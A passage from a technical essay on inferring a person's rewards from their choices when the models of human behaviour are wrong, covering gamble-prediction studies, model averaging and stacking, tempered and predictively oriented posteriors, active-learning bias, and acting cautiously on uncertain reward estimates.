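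| Unconstrained network | Any smooth relation between the pair of gambles and the choice | 84.81% |

Peterson and colleagues also tested a network that could value a gamble in any way, provided that the value did not depend on the other gamble. The network without this restriction predicted better. This is stronger evidence than outperforming a list of theories, because it counts against the whole class of models that value each gamble independently. That class includes the usual Boltzmann model, which has a fixed value for each option and a fixed $\beta$. Adding more utility functions to a library of such models would not make it complete.

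Balcombe and Fraser's results also suggest that context affects choices. Under all three of their assumptions, the best models divide the difference in utility by the range of utilities on offer, so the same difference has less effect when that range is wider.

The classical theories still predict fairly well. Expected utility with a learned utility curve matches the majority's choice only 3.4 percentage points less often than the unconstrained network does. On datasets the size of those from earlier experiments, models designed by people tended to predict better than learned ones. An observer with a few hundred choices from one person may therefore predict better with a theory known to be false than with a learned model.

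### When differences between people look like a failure of every model

Peterson and colleagues mostly predicted the proportion of participants who chose each gamble. Such proportions can contradict a model that every participant follows exactly.

Suppose half of a group values three options at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half is indifferent among them. Everyone follows the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$. Across the group, 69% choose the first option over the second, and 69% choose the second over the third. A Boltzmann model fitted to these proportions predicts that 83% will choose the first option over the third, but only 74% do. An analyst who treated the group as one person might wrongly conclude that the Boltzmann rule was false, or that the options affected each other's value.

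Differences between people probably do not explain all the results with gambles. Peterson and colleagues collected a second dataset of 1,000 problems and found similar results when they evaluated the models on individual participants. When they adjusted their mixture of theories to each person, it modestly improved on the best standard version of prospect theory, with a mean squared error on new decisions of 0.058 compared with 0.063.

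### Hundreds of ways to value another person's money

Libraries of models of social choice have grown too. An early version of Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), *Inferring Hidden Motives*, compared 476 utility functions, and the current version compares 526. The data come from 73 students who repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing points between themselves and another player, and predicted each other's choices. The functions differ in 17 features, such as whether they include altruism, envy of people who have more, or guilt towards people who have less.

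The winning function has seven parameters and includes all three motives. Six well-known functions rank between 255th and 454th. When Stanley and colleagues allowed two functions for the group instead of one, the added function fitted 37 of the 73 people better. This added function measures payoffs against a reference point of 3, the middle of the range.

The seven-parameter function's win is doubtful, because the published scores count its parameters only once, although each of the 73 people has their own values. AIC, one of the paper's two scoring rules, adds a penalty of 2 points per parameter, so giving each person one more parameter should add 146 points. The seven-parameter function fits better than the best four-parameter function by 264 points, but the penalty for its three extra parameters would be 438.

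The low ranks of the well-known functions also need careful interpretation. Andreoni and Miller's function ranks 255th, about 1,080 points behind the best function with the same number of parameters, according to BIC, the paper's other scoring rule. Yet the two equations are almost the same, since both raise each player's payoff to a power and take a weighted sum. Andreoni and Miller's version doesn't allow a negative weight on the other player's payoff, so it cannot describe spite. Its rank may depend as much on the range allowed for the weights as on the theory.

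Stanley and colleagues report that the winning function alone closes 95.4% of the gap between chance and a "ceiling", the score from using the best function in the library for each person. This does not show that the library is nearly complete, because a ceiling defined this way would not reveal an error that all 526 functions share.

There is good reason to suspect such an error. The review *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) describes experiments in which some people share money when they have to play a game of this kind but avoid the game if they can. No utility function that depends only on the money each player receives can explain this.

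An observer who saw only the forced games would infer that these people care how much money the other player gets. They may instead dislike looking selfish, and if so, a helper who arranged more chances to give would not benefit them.

### Larger models of human behaviour

Learned models also predict better in strategic settings. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games. Their neural network predicted people's choices more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behaviour.

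Centaur (2025) is an attempt to cover many kinds of experiment with one model. Its developers fine-tuned an existing language model on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur can make predictions for any experiment a researcher can describe in words.

A model like Centaur is hard to use for reward inference because an observer needs to vary the reward and see how the predictions change. Centaur predicts a choice from a description, without a separate term for what the person wants. A researcher could write different wants into the description, but would have to check that the predictions changed as real people's behaviour does. Experiments that pay participants for reaching a stated goal could provide such a check, though people may make different mistakes when they pursue their own goals.

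### Close enough, and how to measure it

A false model may still be good enough for a particular task. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed experiments in which people saw balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and judged which cage it was. Bayes' rule was the best single model of these judgements. On average, people's chance of picking the right cage was more than 96% of the best possible chance. Yet some people gave too much weight to the sample, and others to what they knew beforehand.

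A helper who assumed that people follow Bayes' rule here would probably do little harm. But the 96% measures how much people lose by their mistakes, not how well the model predicts their choices. Mistakes in nearly even cases lose people little, so they can make many of them and still score highly. Reward inference requires stricter conditions for a small error in the human model to produce only a small error in the reward, as the earlier theorems showed.

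Testing on held-out choices shows which model predicts best, but a model's error also includes randomness that no model could predict. Suppose a person chooses an option with probability $p$, and a model predicts $q$. If $y$ is 1 when she chooses the option and 0 when she does not, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(y - q)^2 = p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is irreducible noise, and the other term is the model's own error. A researcher can estimate the noise by asking people the same question twice. If the two answers are independent, they differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the noise. This also holds for averages over many questions. If people change their answer 30% of the time, no model can have a mean squared error below 0.15. If the best model in the library has a mean squared error of 0.20, the remaining 0.05 corresponds to a typical error of about 22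 percentage points in the predicted probabilities.

People may remember their earlier answer and repeat it, which makes the noise look too small and the models look too inaccurate. Learning between the two questions has the opposite effect. The unconstrained network in Peterson and colleagues' study avoids both problems, but it provides only a lower bound on how well a model could predict, since a better network or one trained on more data might predict more accurately.

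With a good estimate of the noise, a researcher could tell whether a library of models is missing something about the choices in the experiment, and how much. A model that reached the limit set by the noise would predict those choices as well as the true model. It could still have the wrong reward, as in the earlier example where an exponential discounter matched a present-biased person exactly.

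### Better predictions and what people value

The mixture of theories predicts choices well but doesn't settle how people weigh losses against gains. Peterson and colleagues found that it had learned two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one in which losses count for more. It combines them differently for different pairs of gambles. When every outcome of one gamble is worse than every outcome of the other, the model assigns a fixed probability to choosing the worse gamble. An observer can call that choice a mistake by assuming only that people prefer more money to less.

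Loss aversion is harder to interpret. Suppose a person turns down an even chance of winning \$15 or losing \$10. Losing \$10 may really harm her more than winning \$15 would benefit her, in which case a helper should turn down such bets on her behalf. Or she may value the two sums in proportion to their size but react too strongly to the word "lose". Then a helper who turned down a hundred of these bets would cost her \$250 on average. A model can predict her refusal perfectly under either explanation. To choose between them, the helper would need other evidence, such as whether she still refuses after seeing the likely total from a hundred bets. If her answer changed, the helper would also have to decide which answer to trust.

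## Methods for correcting an overconfident reward posterior

A reward posterior can be overconfident because the weights on the models of human behaviour are too extreme, the posterior within each model is too narrow, or all the models misjudge the reward in the same direction. Statisticians have developed remedies for extreme weights and narrow posteriors that often improve predictions. An error that all the models share usually calls for a larger library of models, different data or more caution in acting on the result.

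### Less extreme weights

Besides stacking, Yao and colleagues tested two methods that stay closer to BMA. *Pseudo-BMA* replaces the marginal likelihood with the model's predictions of left-out actions:

$$w_k \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(a_i \mid D_{-i}, M_k)\Big)$$

This makes the weights much less sensitive to the width of the priors. But the differences between the models' sums still grow with the number of choices, so one model ends up with nearly all the weight.

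*Pseudo-BMA+* also accounts for chance variation in which actions were observed. It uses the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives the $n$ observed actions random shares that add up to 1. Each set of shares changes how much each action counts towards the models' scores, and so produces new model weights. The final model weights are averages over many sets of shares.

In the earlier example of a fair coin and two equally wrong models, 32 more heads than tails in 1,000 tosses gives odds of over 400,000 to 1 in favour of the model with a 0.6 chance of heads. Pseudo-BMA+ gives that model a weight of about 0.84. Chance still decides which model gets more weight, but the result no longer looks conclusive. In Yao and colleagues' simulations with no true model among the candidates, pseudo-BMA+ predicted better than BMA and worse than stacking. They recommend it as a substitute when stacking takes too much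 computation.

Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, proposes weights for small samples, where stacking can be unstable. The method first estimates each model's "optimism", which is how much better the model predicts the data used to fit it than it would predict new data. Cross-validation can supply this estimate, as can the number of parameters in simple cases. Models with more optimism $o_k$ get smaller starting weights, proportional to $e^{-o_k}$. The final weights minimise

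$$\sum_k w_k \log \frac{w_k}{w_k^{\text{start}}} \;-\; \sum_i \log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(a_i)$$

where $p_k(a_i)$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to an observed action. The left-hand term is the KL divergence from the starting weights, and the right-hand term measures how badly the mixture fits. With few observations the weights stay near their starting values. As the record grows the fit dominates, and the weights should approach those of stacking.

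Vassend proves that this is the only penalty in a broad class that always agrees with a standard selection rule when the method must choose a single model. According to the paper, the resulting predictions are as good as or better than those from stacking and from weights computed by exponentiating a score, especially in small samples.

The earlier example of the chore shows how the methods differ. A person postpones it on 80% of evenings, and the two candidates predict 90% and 50%. The candidates have no parameters to fit, so Vassend's starting weights are equal. The weight on the 90% model is then:

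| Method | 10 evenings | 100 evenings | 1,000 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMA | 0.82 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |
| Pseudo-BMA+ | 0.70 | 0.94 | over 0.9999 |
| Divergence-based weights | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Stacking | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Pseudo-BMA+ delays the collapse, while divergence-based weights and stacking avoid it. But none of these methods changes the reward estimate within a model. In the earlier discounting example, the two models' reward estimates are 1.87 and 2.23, so any weighted average of them is below the true reward of 3.

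### Weights that depend on the situation

People may be biased only in some settings, such as late at night or when shopping with a credit card. A single set of weights then gives a poor compromise everywhere. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, let the weights vary with the situation. In situation $j$, model $k$ has the weight

$$w_{jk} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{jk}}}{\sum_l e^{\alpha_{jl}}}, \qquad \alpha_{jk} \sim N(\mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

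with $\alpha$ fixed at zero for one reference model. The normal distribution ties the situations together. If the observer has seen only a few choices in some situation, its weights stay close to the average for all situations, and with more choices they move further away. The method estimates $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ from the data too. As $\sigma_k$ approaches zero, the result is ordinary stacking, and as it grows without limit, the result is separate stacking in every situation.

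Yao, Pirš and colleagues warn against letting the weights depend on too many features. If the weights can vary freely with a continuous feature, the optimal solution overfits by giving each observation's full weight to whichever model happened to fit that observation best.

Reward inference poses another difficulty, because the method fits every model to the whole record before calculating any weights. Suppose doing a chore is worth 1 more to a person than postponing it. In the mornings she follows the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$ and postpones 27% of the time. In the evenings a habit adds 2 to the log odds of postponing, so she postpones 73% of the time. The library contains a plain Boltzmann model and one in which the habit acts at all times.

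If the record has as many mornings as evenings, the best estimate under the plain model is that she is indifferent, and under the habit model it is that doing the chore is worth 2 more than not doing it. Both models then predict a 50% chance that she does it at any time of day, so no weights can improve the predictions and hierarchical stacking has no basis for choosing them. Equal weights would give the right average of 1, but only by luck. With three evenings for every morning, they would give 0.53.

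An observer who already knew the reward would not have this problem. The models would predict 27% and 73%, and hierarchical stacking would give more weight to the plain model in the mornings and to the other in the evenings. When the reward is unknown, the observer does better to include the time of day in the human model or to use only the mornings. Both approaches require knowing or guessing when the bias is absent.

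### Raising the likelihood to a power

Another group of methods widens the posterior within each model. The simplest raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1:

$$p_\eta(r \mid D) \propto p(D \mid r)^{\eta}\, p(r)$$

Near its peak at $\hat r$, the log-likelihood is approximately a parabola, $-\tfrac{1}{2} nV (r - \hat r)^2$ plus a constant, where $V$ is the curvature per observation. Multiplying it by $\eta$ makes it flatter but leaves the peak where it was. With a flat prior the posterior is therefore approximately

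$$N\!\left(\hat r,\; \frac{1}{\eta\, n V}\right)$$

and its intervals are $1/\sqrt{\eta}$ times as wide. A power of 1/4 doubles their width. If the prior is not flat, the power also lets it pull the estimate further towards its own centre.

In linear regression with a fixed noise variance, raising the likelihood to the power $\eta$ is the same as assuming a noise variance $1/\eta$ times as large. In the Boltzmann model, it differs from assuming noisier choices, because halving $\beta$ doubles the estimated difference in reward, while the power does not change the estimate.

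If the model's only fault is that it counts the evidence too many times, raising the likelihood to a power can correct the posterior's width exactly. In an earlier example, a person decided once a week whether to do a nightly chore, but the model treated each evening as a new decision. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/7 increases the posterior's standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.35, which matches the real variation in the estimate. It also corrects the odds between models, because each decision had been counted seven times in those too.

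Raising the likelihood to a power below 1 is a poor remedy when the estimate itself is wrong. In the discounting example, the hyperbolic model's estimate after 1,000 choices is 2.23, which is 7.9 standard deviations from the true value of 3. The 95% interval reaches 3 only if the power is about 0.06, which is equivalent to keeping about 60 of the choices. After 10,000 choices, the power has to be about 0.006, which is still equivalent to keeping about 60. The observer would have to discard nearly all new evidence, and could pick the right power only by knowing how large the error was.

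#### When combining bad models predicts well

*Invited discussion to the paper "Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions"* (Grünwald and de Heide, 2018) defends a method of choosing the power from data. Its test comes from earlier work by Grünwald and van Ommen. Each observation is generated by flipping a fair coin. On heads, the position is random and the outcome is random noise around zero. On tails, the position and outcome are both exactly zero. The correct curve is therefore a flat line. The library contains polynomials of increasing complexity, all of which can represent the flat line but wrongly assume equal noise everywhere.

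With 50 observations and 30 models, BMA produced a badly fluctuating curve. Stacking produced a milder version of the same error, while a posterior with the likelihood raised to a power below 1 stayed close to the flat line. Stacking caught up at around 80 observations and BMA at around 120. The comparison uses one simulated record, and Grünwald and de Heide kept only records where a diagnostic suggested stacking was stable, which they acknowledge could bias the result. However, selecting a single model by left-out predictions gave similar errors.

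They attribute the error to *hypercompression*, a problem that Grünwald and van Ommen had identified. A combination of bad curves can get a good logarithmic score because the curves agree near position zero and spread out elsewhere, which imitates the uneven noise. Each curve is still a bad estimate of the average outcome. SafeBayes, the method that Grünwald and de Heide defend, therefore chooses the power with a version of the score that does not reward mixing bad curves.

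Several wrong reward functions might together imitate a person's uneven behaviour, and scoring their combined prediction would favour keeping all of them. Raising the likelihood to a suitable power may prevent this, but it does not bring the estimate closer to the true reward if the single best-fitting reward function is wrong.

### Averaging over resampled records

Huggins and Miller's *bagged posteriors*, mentioned earlier, average the posterior over many resampled records instead of using a power. With records of the original size, the variance of the average has two parts:

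$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(V^{-1} + V^{-1} J V^{-1}\Big)$$

The left-hand part is the usual posterior variance. The right-hand part is the sandwich variance from the earlier theorem on wrong models, which arises because the estimate shifts from one resampled record to the next. If the model is correct, the two parts are equal, so the intervals are about 41% wider than necessary. This extra width is modest for the protection it gives against a model that understates the variation.

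The result depends on which units the observer resamples. In the chore example, resampling single evenings raises the standard deviation only from 0.13 to about 0.19, because it still wrongly treats evenings as independent. Resampling whole weeks gives 0.37, slightly above the real 0.35. Bagging also averages the model weights over the artificial records, so a lucky record produces less extreme weights. But the artificial records contain only the person's observed choices, so the posterior stays centred near the same pseudo-true reward.

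### Posteriors that aim at good predictions

The posteriors described so far still narrow around a single reward as data accumulate, unless the observer keeps lowering the power. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose a posterior that need not do so. Bayes' rule is equivalent to choosing the distribution $Q$ over rewards that minimises

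$$-\sum_i \int \log p(a_i \mid r)\, dQ(r) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

The *predictively oriented*, or PrO, posterior minimises

$$-\sum_i \log \int p(a_i \mid r)\, dQ(r) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

The PrO posterior differs from the standard Bayesian posterior only in the position of the logarithm. Bayes' rule scores each reward separately and then averages the scores, so it favours the single reward that fits best. The PrO posterior averages the predictions and then scores the result, much as stacking does, but over a continuous range of rewards instead of a list of models.

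McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, the PrO posterior predicts better on average than the Bayesian one whenever mixing parameter values improves on the best single value. In one of their examples, a regression coefficient is randomly either 2 or −2. The usual likelihood favours a single value of 0, but the PrO posterior can represent a mixture of 2 and −2, which reproduces the data exactly.

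Sampling from a PrO posterior is hard because it has no explicit formula. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, approximate it by giving the model $m$ copies of its parameters:

$$p(r_1, \dots, r_m \mid D) \propto \prod_i \Big[\tfrac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^m p(a_i \mid r_j)\Big]^{\alpha} \prod_{j=1}^m p(r_j)$$

The exponent $\alpha$ depends on $m$ and on the weight given to the data relative to the prior. Standard software can sample from this formula, and for a given record the approximation error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$.

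The main obstacle to using the PrO posterior for reward inference is its interpretation. The 2025 paper describes the weight on a parameter value as the share of the data that this value fits best. This is not the probability that the person has a particular reward. If someone's choices vary because she is tired on some days, the PrO posterior may spread over several rewards even though she has only one.

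This posterior can also stay wide when the model is correct. Suppose a person postpones a chore on 80% of evenings, as a Boltzmann model predicts if postponing is worth 1.39 more to her than doing it. A mixture with a quarter of its weight on 0 and the rest on 2.20 also predicts 80%. This mixture and a point mass at 1.39 get the same predictive score, so the penalty selects whichever mixture with that score is closest to the prior, and observing more evenings does not narrow the posterior to a point. The 2025 paper proves that the posterior converges to the best mixture only under further conditions, which a single repeated yes-or-no choice presumably fails.

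A PrO posterior may therefore include the true reward more often than BMA does, but part of its width could come from the prior. Unlike SafeBayes, it also gives credit to combinations of rewards that predict well only together. Which approach is better depends on whether the observer wants to predict the person's actions or to learn one reward that explains them.

### A continuous family in place of a list

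Yao and colleagues would prefer a larger model to any weighting of separate candidates. They call building such a model continuous model expansion. In the discounting example, quasi-hyperbolic discounting with an unknown present bias $b$ expands the exponential model, which is the case $b = 1$.

This addresses the reward error directly, because the library now contains the true model. As before, though, the choices determine only the product $bR = 2.16$. Suppose the observer gives $b$ a uniform prior from 0.5 to 1 and $R$ a flat prior. With enough choices to determine the product precisely, the reward posterior has a median of about 3.05 and a 90% interval from 2.24 to 4.17. This interval contains the true reward of 3, but more choices of this kind would not narrow it.

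That width fairly describes what these choices reveal, but it is determined by the prior on $b$. If the observer had allowed only values from 0.8 to 1, the posterior would lie between 2.16 and 2.70, which excludes the true value. The earlier questions about two delayed options could separate $b$ from $R$. Without such questions, a larger family replaces a confident wrong answer with a wide posterior whose accuracy depends on the prior.

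Larger families are also harder to fit. Yao and colleagues note that a joint mixture model can become unstable when its components are similar and the sample is small, unless the researcher adds a strong prior. Even a continuous family of discount functions does not model a person who forgets.

### Low rationality as a warning sign

An observer might try to detect an inadequate library before trusting any average. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe earlier work by Bobu and others in which a robot checks how well its possible objectives explain a person's input and flags any input they explain poorly. The check uses the estimated rationality coefficient, $\beta$. If no available reward makes the person's actions look sensible, the best-fitting $\beta$ is close to zero, and the robot learns little from those actions.

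Suppose a robot can represent only two objectives, keeping a cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop, while a person keeps pushing the robot's arm away from her face. The pushes look random under both objectives, so the estimate of $\beta$ is low, which correctly suggests that the robot lacks an objective. A low $\beta$ could also come from a clumsy person whose objective the robot can already represent. The robot would then wrongly infer that an objective is missing, but it would lose only some information.

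The check fails when a wrong reward fits well. Suppose a person would be better off by 1 unit if she did a chore, but has a strong habit of postponing it. The observer considers only two rewards, one favouring doing the chore by 1 and the other favouring postponing it by 1, which keeps $\beta$ separate from the scale of the reward. If the habit makes her postpone 80% of the time, the observer infers that she prefers postponing, with $\beta = 1.39$. If a stronger habit makes her postpone 99% of the time, the observer infers the same preference with $\beta = 4.6$, so she appears more rational as her habit gets stronger.

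Ghosal and colleagues found a similar result when they simulated extreme myopia, since the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour almost perfectly whatever the true reward was. So although a low $\beta$ is a reason to doubt the inferred reward, a high $\beta$ is not evidence that the reward is right.

### Choosing new questions

If the candidates disagree about some untried situation, the natural next step is to observe the person there. Many active-learning methods instead assume a model and ask the question expected to reduce uncertainty about its parameters the most, which works well if the model is right.

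*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a learner's model of human behaviour is wrong. The learner asked simulated people whether they would accept or refuse 200 gambles, each with a possible gain and a possible loss. It assumed that they followed expected utility theory. When they did, adaptive questions led to good predictions faster than random ones. When they followed prospect theory instead, adaptive questions led to worse predictions than random ones across the 200 gambles, averaged over 1,000 simulations. Larger departures from expected utility generally made the problem worse.

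This happens because the questions a learner selects as most informative can be unrepresentative. Suppose an observer uses only the exponential model in the discounting example. Once the observer has a rough estimate of the reward, the most informative question under that model always has a delay of 1 day, because the reward affects the choice most at that delay. An observer who then asks only that question infers a reward of 2.00 and predicts a 61% chance that the person will wait 3 days. With equal numbers of questions at all three delays, the prediction was 59%. The true figure is 56%.

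The reward estimate moves slightly closer to the truth, from 1.87 to 2.00, so worse predictions do not always mean a worse reward estimate. But the record now contains less evidence about the human model. The hyperbolic model can also fit the one-day choices exactly, with a reward of 2.25, and those choices favour neither model.

Sloman and colleagues suggest assuming noisier behaviour as a partial remedy. In their regression simulations, multiplying the assumed standard deviation of the noise by ten removed the disadvantage of adaptive questions. The improvement was nearly the same when they kept the questions fixed, so it came from the wider predictions rather than better questions. This result is weaker than it may seem, because with ten times the standard deviation, the same error in the fitted curve lowers the logarithmic score by only a hundredth as much. The score could therefore recover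 even if the parameter estimates did not. Sloman and colleagues also recommend tests for misspecification and some exploratory questions, which seem more useful than assuming extra noise for finding out that a human model is wrong.

#### Asking about what earlier data left out

Merker, Walker and Bobu direct questions at the parts of the reward that a person taught badly. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may focus on the laptop and forget about the distance to other people. The robot's first estimate of how much that distance matters is then unreliable, and ordinary active learning uses its early questions to correct the error.

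One method first sorts the features of the task into well taught, badly taught and irrelevant. It keeps the posterior from the demonstrations for the well-taught features, makes it flat for the badly taught ones, and concentrates it near zero for the irrelevant ones. The robot then asks the person to choose between two movements. Because the distribution is flat for the badly taught features, the robot asks about those. It can also tell the person which features to think about.

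In simulations of two robot-arm tasks, the method earned on average 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after 5 questions and 11.3% more after 10. In a study with 12 people, both the altered distribution and the explanations improved the learned reward after 10 questions. The method discards evidence only where it is likely to mislead, instead of widening the posterior everywhere. It could therefore correct an error that every model inherits from the same poor demonstrations.

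The evidence is limited because the study's participants were pursuing objectives that the researchers had given them. The robot in the study also received the correct diagnosis, so the study does not test how well it finds the badly taught features. In the simulations, mistakes in the diagnosis made the robot discard good information. The method still assumes Boltzmann rationality when it interprets the answers, so a person whose choices between movements reflect the same bias as her demonstrations would teach the robot the same error again.

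### Acting on rewards that the weights have discarded

A helper that can't get better data can still use its posterior cautiously. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider an agent with two conflicting estimates of a person's reward. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. The estimate based on her words gives high confidence that she prefers toast, while the one based on her behaviour gives equally high confidence that she prefers cake. If the agent multiplied the two likelihoods, the result would depend on tiny probabilities in their tails, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues retain both rewards as possibilities.

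Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) simulates a set of behaviour in which a random share comes from an agent pursuing the first reward and the rest from an agent pursuing the second. It then infers a single reward that would explain the whole set. Repeating this with different shares gives a distribution over rewards. If the agent plans with the same amount of noise as the method assumes, following any reward in this distribution is provably never worse for Alice, on average, than following the worse of the two original rewards.

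The guarantee is modest, because both original rewards may be bad. A more cautious version, MIRD-IF, also includes rewards that take the value of some features from one source and the rest from the other. This helps when the two sources are wrong about different features.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the methods in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but cannot reverse any step. It prefers actions that preserve its options. In one test, the first reward gives 3 for cake, the second gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. Under MIRD, the agent should make dough, which is useful for both cake and toast. Under MIRD-IF, it should leave the flour as it is, because one of the possible rewards values only pasta.

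Leaving the flour wastes time if one of the sources is correct, but making dough destroys the option Alice wants if both are wrong about her favourite. As an agent puts more trust in what its sources agree on, it protects her less against the errors they share.

A helper with a library could apply the same idea by keeping every model's reward estimate, even for models whose weight BMA has reduced to almost nothing. This protects the person only if one of those low-weight estimates leads to the right decision. In the discounting example, keeping both estimates makes no difference to a helper who can buy the item for 2.5, because both are below that price.

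The wider posterior from the continuous family does lead to a different decision. With $b$ between 0.5 and 1, the item's expected value is about 3.12, so a helper that maximises expected reward buys it. A helper that buys only if the purchase is worthwhile under every remaining reward would still refuse, because the item could be worth as little as 2.16, and refusing leaves her 0.5 worse off. The helper could ask her first, but under this posterior even a perfectly reliable answer would improve the expected result by only about 0.04. If answering is more trouble to her than that, the helper should buy without asking.
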